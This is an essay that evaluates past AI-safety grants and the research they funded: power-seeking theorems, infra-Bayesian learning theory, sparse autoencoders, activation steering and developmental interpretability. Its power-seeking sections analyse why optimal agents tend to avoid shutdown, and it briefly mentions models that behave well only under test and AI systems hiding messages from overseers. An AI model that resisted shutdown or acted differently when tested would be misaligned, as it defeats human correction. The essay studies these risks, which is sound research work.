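In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Turner, a third-year PhD student in computer science who taught to support himself, so that he could spend more time on alignment. The stated purpose was a thesis on "mild optimization and corrigibility", meaning AI systems that don't pursue a goal to extremes and that let people correct them. Habryka liked the way Turner worked. Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks, started on open problems before he had finished studying, and asked for criticism early. But Habryka thought Turner's actual subject, measuring how much an AI changes its surroundings,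 was very unlikely to help with the core problems of alignment. He probably wouldn't have recommended the grant if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about that subject.

In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Kosoy $100,000 to create a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment. This time Habryka did not object to the research direction, but he had not managed to understand it fully. He relied on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere, almost all of whom thought her approach worth pursuing. He was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round.

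### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner's method for avoiding side effects penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals. An agent that pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it out is penalized because it can no longer do many other things. An agent is also penalized for disabling its off-switch, because that would increase what it can do. In a 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues tested the method in a large simulated world, where an agent learned to clear away red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns, even though nobody had told it that the patterns mattered.

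The ability to achieve many different goals is also a reasonable definition of power. From autumn 2019 Turner worked on whether most agents have a reason to seek power, a question that isn't in the fund's description of the grant. Researchers had argued informally since 2008 that most do. This idea, called instrumental convergence, covers the stop button problem and gathering resources, which helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues posted the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in December 2019, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, published it in 2021.

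The paper describes the world as a Markov decision process: a list of states, the actions available in each state, and the chances of where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time, though a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let V(s) be the most the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) the reward at s itself. Then:

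POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average is over many possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one leads to state A, where the agent stays forever. The right one leads to a junction, from which the agent can move to B or C and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares so much about the distant future that the reward at the junction hardly matters. The power of A is 1/2, the average reward there. The junction has more power, about 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of B and C, and the larger of two such random rewards averages 2/3.

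A, B and C are equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them are behind the right-hand button, so pressing it is best for two-thirds of reward functions. If A represents shutdown, most reward functions therefore give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If the junction led to 99 end states instead of two, 99% of reward functions would. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the theory, uses a similar example and points out that the result depends on the agent caring enough about later rewards. An agent that cares only about the next step compares A with the junction itself, and either is equally likely to have the higher reward.

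The published theorem applies to any reward function, without requiring random, independent rewards, and covers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Suppose the left button leads to A, and the right button lets the agent choose between B and C. If A, B and C have rewards of 3, 1 and 2, the left button is best. Of the six ways to assign these rewards, however, the left button is best in two and the right button in four. In general, if the options behind one action include a relabeled copy of the options behind another, the first action is best in at least as many rearrangements as the second.

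The result is less obvious than it may sound, because an action that leads to more power can be optimal for fewer reward functions. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power measures how well the agent can do on average, while the theorem concerns how often an action is best.

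### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledged the theorem's main limits. It covers only optimal agents that can see everything relevant in a world with finitely many states, and real systems are rarely optimal. It doesn't prove that a power-seeking agent would take power from people, which they only conjecture. Developers also don't choose reward functions at random, since they usually try to specify a good one.

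In an early forum discussion, another researcher told Turner that it was a mistake to think about optimal behavior at all. The researcher argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so it might have little in common with a neural network that is merely good at its task. The researcher also thought that the goals a network learns could be very different from the reward functions people train it on. Turner replied that one has to start with a simplified model and then add the complications that matter. He later wrote in the same thread that the critic had been right and that not listening had been "a serious error".

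The second objection is probably the more damaging. During training, reward reinforces whatever the network did to earn it, but the trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for opening chests with keys learned to pursue the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. So even if two thirds of reward functions favor an action, the share of trained agents that take it could be quite different.

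Two later papers tried to close the gap. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They found a similar tendency in many kinds of decision-makers, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect them toward different outcomes. The two-button example gives an idea of why, since an agent that picks the best end state half the time and a random one otherwise still avoids A in two thirds of cases.

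Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, dealt with training more directly. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This conclusion, too, is only as reliable as the assumptions about which goals training produces.

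In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting end states. He imagines that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. In the two-button example, this would mean splitting A into ten such states. Only two of the twelve end states would then be behind the right button, so 10 out of 12 reward functions would favor Dreamland and the shutdown problem would seem to be solved. But a sensible agent would presumably see that the ten states are much the same and value them alike, in which case the number of end states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

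Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values doesn't necessarily produce values the agent could easily have had. A person might help an old lady cross the street, or might rob, blackmail or murder her. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange the values of those four outcomes rank a crime highest, but this doesn't mean that a decent person could easily have been a criminal. The argument seems right about the theorem. It doesn't show that training will give AI systems decent values, though, which many alignment researchers doubt.

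The idea of instrumental convergence may be right even if this proof tells us little. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticizes the theorems for their specific assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions agents face, but argues that such results are more likely to predict what AI systems do if those systems get a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

Turner himself has become one of the harshest critics of the original result. In September 2021 he told AXRP that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the properties people want from a very powerful AI, partly because of the power-seeking paper. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it beautiful, technically correct and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He warned that it could damage readers' intuitions. The next year he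 wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper so it would stop misleading people. He thinks better of the 2022 sequel, which at least has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

### An agent that can't imagine the true world

Kosoy's agenda builds on learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can find out from data and how quickly. Its usual measure of failure is regret, which is how much less reward the learner earned than the best strategy would have.

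A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. The standard guarantees hold only if the list includes the true hypothesis. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time, but the real figure is 51%. After 10,000 flips with 5,100 heads, the learner will be practically certain that the figure is 70%, favoring it over 30% by odds of more than 10^73 to 1.

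A longer list of hypotheses would help with the coin, but no list can include a complete description of the real world. Kosoy explained on AXRP in March 2021 that an agent has to be able to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and therefore simpler than the world, which includes the agent.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in August 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. Such a hypothesis can be right about one part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward across the distributions in the set.

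*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A gambler chooses between two slot machines that each pay either $1 or nothing. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change before every round, possibly because someone is working against the gambler, so past results don't help predict future ones. In the worst case, the first machine pays an average of 30 cents per round and the second pays 40, so an infra-Bayesian gambler always plays the second.

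A Bayesian gambler first has to decide how likely each probability is. If all values in the ranges are equally likely, the machines are worth 50 and 60 cents, and the Bayesian makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian. If the second range is instead 0.2 to 1, the second machine is still worth 60 cents to the Bayesian, but its worst case falls to 20 cents, so the infra-Bayesian switches to the first machine. Whether switching is wise depends on whether anyone is really working against the gambler.

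The theory also has its own rule for learning from evidence. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned in them. Without this record, an agent that considers only worst cases could make a sensible plan and then abandon it halfway through because the observation had changed which case was worst.

### From long posts to a working agent

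The theory first appeared in long, technical forum posts. Late in 2021 Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, an attempt to describe how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Kosoy discussed it on AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes a way to use this theory for alignment, called "Physicalist Superimitation". An AI following this method would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. Kosoy presents the method as a hypothesis, not something a developer could build now.

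The results in standard academic form came later. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), studies a harder version of the slot machine problem above, in which the agent doesn't know the ranges and has to learn what each machine can do while an adversary chooses among the possibilities. Kosoy gave an algorithm for certain cases and proved a limit on its regret, measured against the best reward the agent could guarantee if it knew the rules. Appel and Kosoy extended this kind of result to a much wider class of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that may give several answers when they can't settle on one.

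Kosoy is now doing a PhD at the Technion, in the group of the learning theorist Shay Moran. She is also research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, and says her work there is the same as her PhD research. Specialists outside alignment can check theorems about slot machines and prediction, so checking her results no longer depends entirely on a few forum readers. But reviewers of a learning theory paper don't need to judge whether its theorems will help to align an AI.

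Few people work on the agenda. Kosoy wrote in a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that it still had "more shovel-ready open problems than researchers". Another reader thought the agenda was underrated, partly because people who hope to automate alignment research seldom ask what the automated researchers should work on. Kosoy has mentored students through MATS, and some of her lectures to them are online. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts, is an easier introduction for beginners. In *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, MATS participants reported that they had tried to repair one of Kosoy's ideas but failed to find a version that worked.

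The most practical advance so far came in May 2026, when Aryal and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated decisions, almost six years after the theory appeared. The paper's fifteen authors, who do not include Kosoy, worked through SPAR, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors.

In one experiment, the better of two slot machines could be a trap that occasionally took 1,000 points from the player. When nearly all the worlds contained a trap but a Bayesian agent started out 99% sure that there was none, the agent hit a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with accurate initial beliefs did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the accurate Bayesian agent.

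The theory can protect an agent whose beliefs are badly wrong, but it greatly reduces the agent's performance when those beliefs are right. The experiments involve two machines and a handful of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the method to decisions with several steps, let alone to large neural networks.

### The two grants after two years

Turner's grant would have been easy to evaluate in the spring of 2021. Turner had published a paper on side effects at a leading conference, the power-seeking paper was public and would soon appear at the same conference, and the thesis was well under way. Sempere's review came a couple of months later, and although the verdict on Turner isn't public, it's hard to see how this record could have fallen short of the fund's expectations. An evaluator might also have noted that Turner already had a place in a PhD program, so the grant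 gave him time rather than launching his career.

The same evaluator would probably have overrated the theorem's importance. Conference reviewers check whether a result is correct, new and interesting, but they don't have to decide whether real AI systems resemble the agents it describes. Turner came to think that real systems don't. He has also written that his work on side effects hasn't yet mattered for advanced AI, which is close to what Habryka predicted in 2019. Habryka had more confidence in the researcher than in the topic, and an evaluator who only counted papers on the topic would have missed that.

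Kosoy's grant would have looked much less impressive in November 2022. The posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism came out three months before the grant, so the fund couldn't take credit for them. Since then there had been a long work on physicalism, two podcast interviews and an advertisement for someone to help explain the theory, but apparently no conference paper and no program that used it. An evaluator who didn't know the mathematics would have had to write "too little information to judge" or repeat what the references had said two years earlier.

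By late 2026 the same evaluator could cite a thesis, two papers with formal results and an agent built by outsiders. That is a respectable return on $100,000 if the grant helped Kosoy stay in research long enough to produce it, but these results don't show whether the theory will ever make an AI safer. A learning theorist could check one of the proofs for a modest fee, but judging the theory's value for alignment takes someone who knows both fields well, and many such people are Kosoy's collaborators or former students.

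## Sparse autoencoders and activation steering

Wentworth, Turner and Kosoy used their grants mainly to prove things about idealized agents. Other grantees experimented on language models, where a researcher can often find out within days whether an idea works. They contributed to sparse autoencoders, which help researchers read what a model represents, and activation steering, which changes what it represents. Both methods are now widely used.

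### One neuron, several meanings

A language model turns each word or piece of a word (a token) into a long list of numbers, which each of its layers updates. Researchers want to know what the numbers mean, but looking at one neuron at a time often doesn't help. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features of the text than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

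A layer with only two neurons could represent three features, such as French, computer code and legal language, by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for code and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. The first neuron would then go up for French and down for both code and law, so it would have no simple meaning. The scheme works only if few features are active at once. If all three were equally active, the directions would cancel out and both neurons would be at zero, as if no feature were active.

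A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these arrows from the model's activity alone. It describes the activity x as a sum of features from a large dictionary, each with a strength c of zero or more, and adds them up again to get a reconstruction x̂. Training looks for the dictionary with the lowest loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, with a weight, α, that the researcher chooses.

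Suppose a French text puts the two neurons at (2, 0). The autoencoder can describe this as French with a strength of 2. French at 3 plus code and law at 1 each would give the same point, but the total activity would be 5 instead of 2, so the penalty favors the simpler description. The penalty also lowers the strength slightly. If α is 0.2, the loss is lowest when French has a strength of 1.9, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the error it introduces.

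Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means.

### The independent paper

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders to address superposition in a 2022 forum post. Sharkey and four others then tried the method on ordinary language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023). They mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public models with 6 and 24 layers. A typical autoencoder took less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor, so people without access to a company's computers could do this research.

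To test whether the features made sense, the team used a scoring method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five fragments of text in which a feature was highly active and wrote an explanation of it. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity in ten other fragments, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The explanation "words beginning with w" predicted activity well, for example, while "actions performed by a subject or object" was useless. On average the features scored far higher than single neurons, random directions and the results of two older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

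An explanation can fit a feature that the model never uses, so the team also tested how changing features affected the model's output. They gave the model sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob", and copied in activity from a version of the sentence with a different name. They needed to change fewer features than with one of the older methods to make the model's predictions match those for the second sentence. Turning off a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly made an "s" less likely to come next, as one would expect from words like "let's".

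But the dictionaries missed a lot. When the team replaced the activity of one layer in the smaller model with the dictionary's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly like going from 25 equally likely options for the next token to 40.

### What the grants were for

Several of the five researchers had grants. Robert Huben had one from Open Philanthropy, and Hoagy Cunningham had help from MATS. Logan Riggs, whom the Long-Term Future Fund lists as Logan Smith, had been receiving $40,000 from the fund every six months for two years.

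Zhang and colleagues praise the autoencoder research in a note on a $40,000 grant to Smith, but the grant's stated purpose was to create "language model (LM) tools to aid alignment research". The fund had described a grant to Smith in almost the same words in January 2022, before anyone on the team had worked on autoencoders. According to Bergal and colleagues, Smith's next grant, in September 2022, was to study how rewards in training shape a system's values. The first listed grant to Smith that mentions sparse autoencoders is from October 2023, after the paper was out. That month the fund also listed $35,923 for Cunningham, partly to draft a paper on the project, and $7,929 for Aidan Ewart. Cunningham's previous grant, $20,000 in 2022, was for preventing AI systems from hiding messages in their internal representations.

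An evaluator who checked only whether Smith had built language model tools would have missed the most important result. This is a good reason to judge grants as Sempere did, allowing for changes of plan, though it is only one case and was not chosen at random.

### Anthropic's version

Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues at Anthropic published their paper in October 2023, a few weeks after the independent team. Their language model was much simpler, with a single layer and 512 neurons, but they trained their autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the independent team used. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When the researchers held this feature at its maximum, the model began to write in Arabic.

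Bricken and colleagues also ran checks that the independent team had not. One author rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12, well above the 8 that the team considered quite interpretable. A second model, trained from a different random start, had many similar features. When the researchers shuffled a model's weights, they found features for single words but could make little sense of the rest, so the original features were not just patterns in the text.

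Zhang, who admitted to not being an expert, considered both teams' work among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability that year. The senior researcher who objected thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable, arguing that Anthropic, unlike the independent team, had provided enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found this argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

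The senior researcher seems to be right that Anthropic's evidence was stronger, and others did build on it. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, an outside researcher repeated the experiment and released the code and the trained autoencoders. But the experiment used a one-layer model, which is much simpler than a useful one. Bricken and colleagues wrote that other people's results on larger models made them more confident that their own would generalize, and the independent team had supplied some of those results. The independent paper also appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Recent work such as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still cites the two papers together, although papers are sometimes cited only because they were early.

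### Two teams, one discovery

If Anthropic was about to publish the same method anyway, the independent paper made it available only a few weeks sooner. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's paper added little because the independent one was already out. Suppose the method was worth $1 million to the field and either team would have delivered all of it. The field would have lost almost nothing without one team but the whole $1 million without both, so an evaluator who considers each team separately would credit them with almost none of the value they produced.

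The small figure is the relevant one for a funder deciding whether to pay for one more team, but the funder would have had to know what Anthropic was doing. In *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, one of the independent paper's authors wrote that they believed both teams were pleasantly surprised to learn about each other. The author regarded the two papers as a form of replication, which has its own value. A reader concluded more bleakly that many teams were racing for the easiest results and that no single team was critical.

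The publication dates may also understate what the independent researchers contributed. They had been posting interim results for months. Bricken and colleagues cite several of these posts by Smith, Cunningham and Huben, and credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. If the posts persuaded Anthropic to concentrate on the method sooner, the grants achieved more than a few weeks' head start. The independent author did not know how directly the 2022 post had inspired Anthropic, and no public evidence seems to settle this.

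The grants also affected careers. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the fund's autoencoder researchers. Cunningham co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) show that Cunningham was still working on the method in January 2025. If Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone equally good, this gain too was smaller than it appears.

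The success of these grants made further ones less valuable. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become interested in the field, partly thanks to the fund's own grantees.

### Bloom, Neuronpedia and the tools

Two much smaller grants helped make the method easier to use. In July 2023, two of Manifund's regrantors gave Joseph Bloom $25,000 for six months of research and gave Neuronpedia $2,500, its first funding. Neuronpedia began as a game and became a website where researchers can look up a model's features and read descriptions of them. Bloom later released SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's open models. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund counts the two grants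 among its biggest successes and reports that both DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia.

There is independent evidence that people use these tools. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), for example, takes its autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2 and its feature descriptions from Neuronpedia. For software, this kind of use is unusually easy to check.

It is harder to tell how much of this resulted from Manifund's grant. The Long-Term Future Fund had given Bloom $50,000 five months earlier to research a different kind of network, one that chooses actions in a simulated environment. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated that grant, expected that without it Bloom would look for other funding and then for an engineering job at a safety organization. Larsen encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs anyway, because people generally get more done in an organization than on their own. Gemma Scope came out in August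 2024, long after the six months that Manifund funded, and Neuronpedia later received money from at least four other funders. But Manifund's grant was only $2,500, so it would have been worthwhile even if it only slightly improved the project's chances of surviving.

### Later doubts about sparse autoencoders

The independent team hoped that their method would be a step toward "enumerative safety", the idea that researchers could list and understand all of a model's features and so guarantee that it won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people. That guarantee would require sparse autoencoders to find the right features and miss none.

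The developers of sparse autoencoders had doubts from the start about whether the method finds a single correct set of features. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity, in which no point stood out as correct. They took this as some evidence that there is no single right dictionary of features. In an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team wrote that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true features".

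*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a member of the independent team, was more critical. Anthropic had named one feature of Claude after the Golden Gate Bridge, but the critic estimated from a graph that less than 10% of the feature's activity had anything to do with the bridge. The name fitted only when the feature was very active. The critic also thought Anthropic's results showed that the method could not reliably find a specific feature someone was looking for. That would be a serious weakness for a safety researcher who wants to know, for example, whether a model represents an intention to deceive.

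The criticism spread in 2025. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues, including Bloom and Sharkey, argued that sparse autoencoders do not find a standard set of basic units. Other researchers showed that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that using the features to detect concepts in a model's activity had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope, made sparse autoencoders a lower priority that March after disappointing results in practical tests.

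(Bussmann is also a good example of an upskilling grant. In June 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund paid him $9,057 for two months, to find out whether alignment research suited him and to choose a direction. The only promised output was a written reflection. He later helped to develop two new kinds of sparse autoencoder, as well as to show the limits of the method.)

Research from 2026 casts doubt on the tests used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Anton Korznikov and colleagues replaced parts of autoencoders with random values and found that these versions did about as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in automated interpretability scores comes from how researchers set up the scoring. The independent 2023 paper relied mainly on such scores, but it compared its features with several alternatives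 under the same setup, so its ranking is more trustworthy than any individual score. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder can work well without learning features that another training run would reproduce.

More direct tests have also been discouraging. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) made pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching features changed. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse. *The Model Organism Lottery* gave models hidden quirks and compared methods for uncovering them. It left sparse autoencoders out of its main results because their features were too noisy on prompts unrelated to the quirk.

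Even so, some researchers are trying to make the method more reliable, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) surveys, among other work, attempts to use the features to remove knowledge from models, improve search and select training data. Sparse autoencoders are popular in research despite their well-known faults, but a complete and trustworthy list of a model's features seems further away than it did in 2023.

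Zhang's praise was reasonable when the method was new and spreading quickly. An evaluator today could be more certain that the independent work influenced other researchers, but less certain that this influence made AI safer. The same is true of Anthropic's paper, so which team deserved more credit matters less than it seemed to in 2024.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without a dictionary or any further training. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activity of one layer each time. The difference between the two is a direction, and adding a multiple of it while the model processes a new prompt pushes the output toward love:

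new activity = old activity + k × (activity for "Love" − activity for "Hate")

If the layer had only two neurons, with activity (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the difference would be (2, −1). With k = 1, the researcher would add this difference to an activity of (0, 4) to get (2, 3). Anthropic did something similar when it held the Arabic feature at its maximum, but it got the direction from a sparse autoencoder.

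In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $115,411 to a five-person team led by Alex Turner, who had moved on from power-seeking theorems. The team studied a network that solves mazes, then applied steering to GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, still disagreed with most of the topics Turner chose, but he called steering an "obvious thing to try that could maybe help" and wanted the field to do much more of it. He also thought it especially important to reward a researcher whose results had partly proved him wrong about a direction he had considered unpromising.

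The fund then gave $40,000 to two of the researchers, Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, to turn the team's forum posts into academic papers with the help of outside writers. The main results were already public, so the grant paid to bring them to a new audience. The fund's managers hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous and that the papers would attract other machine learning researchers. They also wanted to find out whether outside writers could do this kind of work in general, which would save senior researchers a lot of time.

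Academic presentation has its own risks. Habryka deeply regretted the formal style of Turner's earlier power-seeking paper, which he thought had led people to overestimate what the paper proved. He had often noticed the same problem in papers written partly to make the field look respectable.

The steering grant produced two preprints, one on language models and one on the maze network. Its stated purpose was publication at a conference, but as far as Zhang knew, neither paper had been published at one by the time of the fund's report. MacDiarmid later joined Anthropic and, like Cunningham, co-wrote the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet.

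The managers worried mainly that better control over a model's output makes the model easier to sell, which could speed up the development of more powerful systems. Zhang pointed out that the same is true of other alignment methods with commercial uses, including training on human feedback, and guessed that the fund had made the right decision.

These two papers probably had little commercial effect, because a company that wants a friendlier chatbot can already give it instructions or train it further. Those alternatives also limit the benefit for safety, since developers would need steering mainly when instructions and training have failed, for example with a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Making GPT-2 XL sound more loving is weak evidence that steering would work in such cases.

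## Developmental interpretability and follow-on funding as a measure

Developmental interpretability follows a network through training to try to see its internal structures form, whereas sparse autoencoders describe a network at one moment, usually after training. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and colleagues $143,200 to find out within six months whether developmental interpretability was a viable approach to alignment. Three years later, the team had become part of an organization with a $160 million grant, and Manifund argued that this one success had justified the cost of its whole regranting program.

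Evan Hubinger gave the most, and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave the rest. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS. In a review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) calls this use of an expert's private knowledge the sweet spot for regranting.

In its Manifund proposal, the team promised papers and a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities. It expected to have enough evidence after six months to confirm that the approach was viable, and to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

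### Flat directions in the loss landscape

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters. Around a low point, some changes to the parameters raise the loss and others leave it unchanged. The more changes there are that leave it unchanged, the more degenerate the landscape is at that point. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, connects this degeneracy to what a model learns and when.

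The theory's measure of degeneracy is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and apart from a logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. Take a model with two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε, so λ = 1. If w₂ makes no difference and the loss is just w₁², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴, which is very flat in the w₂ direction but not perfectly flat, gives 3/4. A lower coefficient therefore means more degeneracy, and in simple cases each parameter that the data pins down adds 1/2.

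According to the theory, a Bayesian learner with n examples favors solutions with a low value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

With few examples, the learner can settle on a simple solution despite its higher loss. As the number of examples grows, the loss matters more, and the learner can switch abruptly to a solution that is more accurate but less degenerate.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives values for a small network that must represent six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the features in a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another arranges all six in a hexagon, which pins down three more parameters and raises λ to 8.5 but lowers the loss to 0.04819. The pentagon has the lower, and therefore better, score with 100 examples (39.1 versus 44.0), but the hexagon does with 1,000 (106.9 versus 117.1). The switch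 comes at about 450 examples by this rough calculation, which leaves out smaller terms.

### Five stages in a small language model

Developers don't train networks by Bayesian learning, and nobody fully understands how the two are related. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar stages in ordinary training anyway. They estimated λ again and again while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. Their method starts from the network's current parameters, wanders randomly nearby and records the loss:

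λ ≈ nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the start)

Here β controls how strongly the random walk is biased toward low loss. For a loss of w², the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

The researchers divided training into five stages by placing a boundary wherever the estimate briefly leveled off, then checked what the model was learning in each. In the first stage it learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second, common longer phrases. In the third and fourth it built an induction circuit, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. After reading "Vanessa Kosoy" once, a model with this circuit will predict "Kosoy" the next time it reads "Vanessa".

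Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the training from other random starting points. They also found stages in a much smaller network trained on regression problems, where simpler measures of the landscape's curvature did not show clear boundaries between the stages. In some stages the loss barely changed while the coefficient fell substantially, so the coefficient can reveal changes that a developer watching only the loss would miss.

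They reasonably call this evidence preliminary, because they found the boundaries first and then searched a range of measurements for matching changes. This is weaker evidence than predicting what would form and when. However, they didn't pick the induction circuit to suit their theory, since other researchers had already described how it forms in the same type of model.

### Doubts about the theory and the estimates

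The proposal said there were good reasons to believe that training is dominated by phase transitions, which are abrupt changes like water freezing. When the team launched as a nonprofit called Timaeus in October 2023, its founders wrote that the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody yet knew how common such transitions were, or whether they were a good target for alignment. One reader doubted that anyone had shown a true phase transition in a realistic network.

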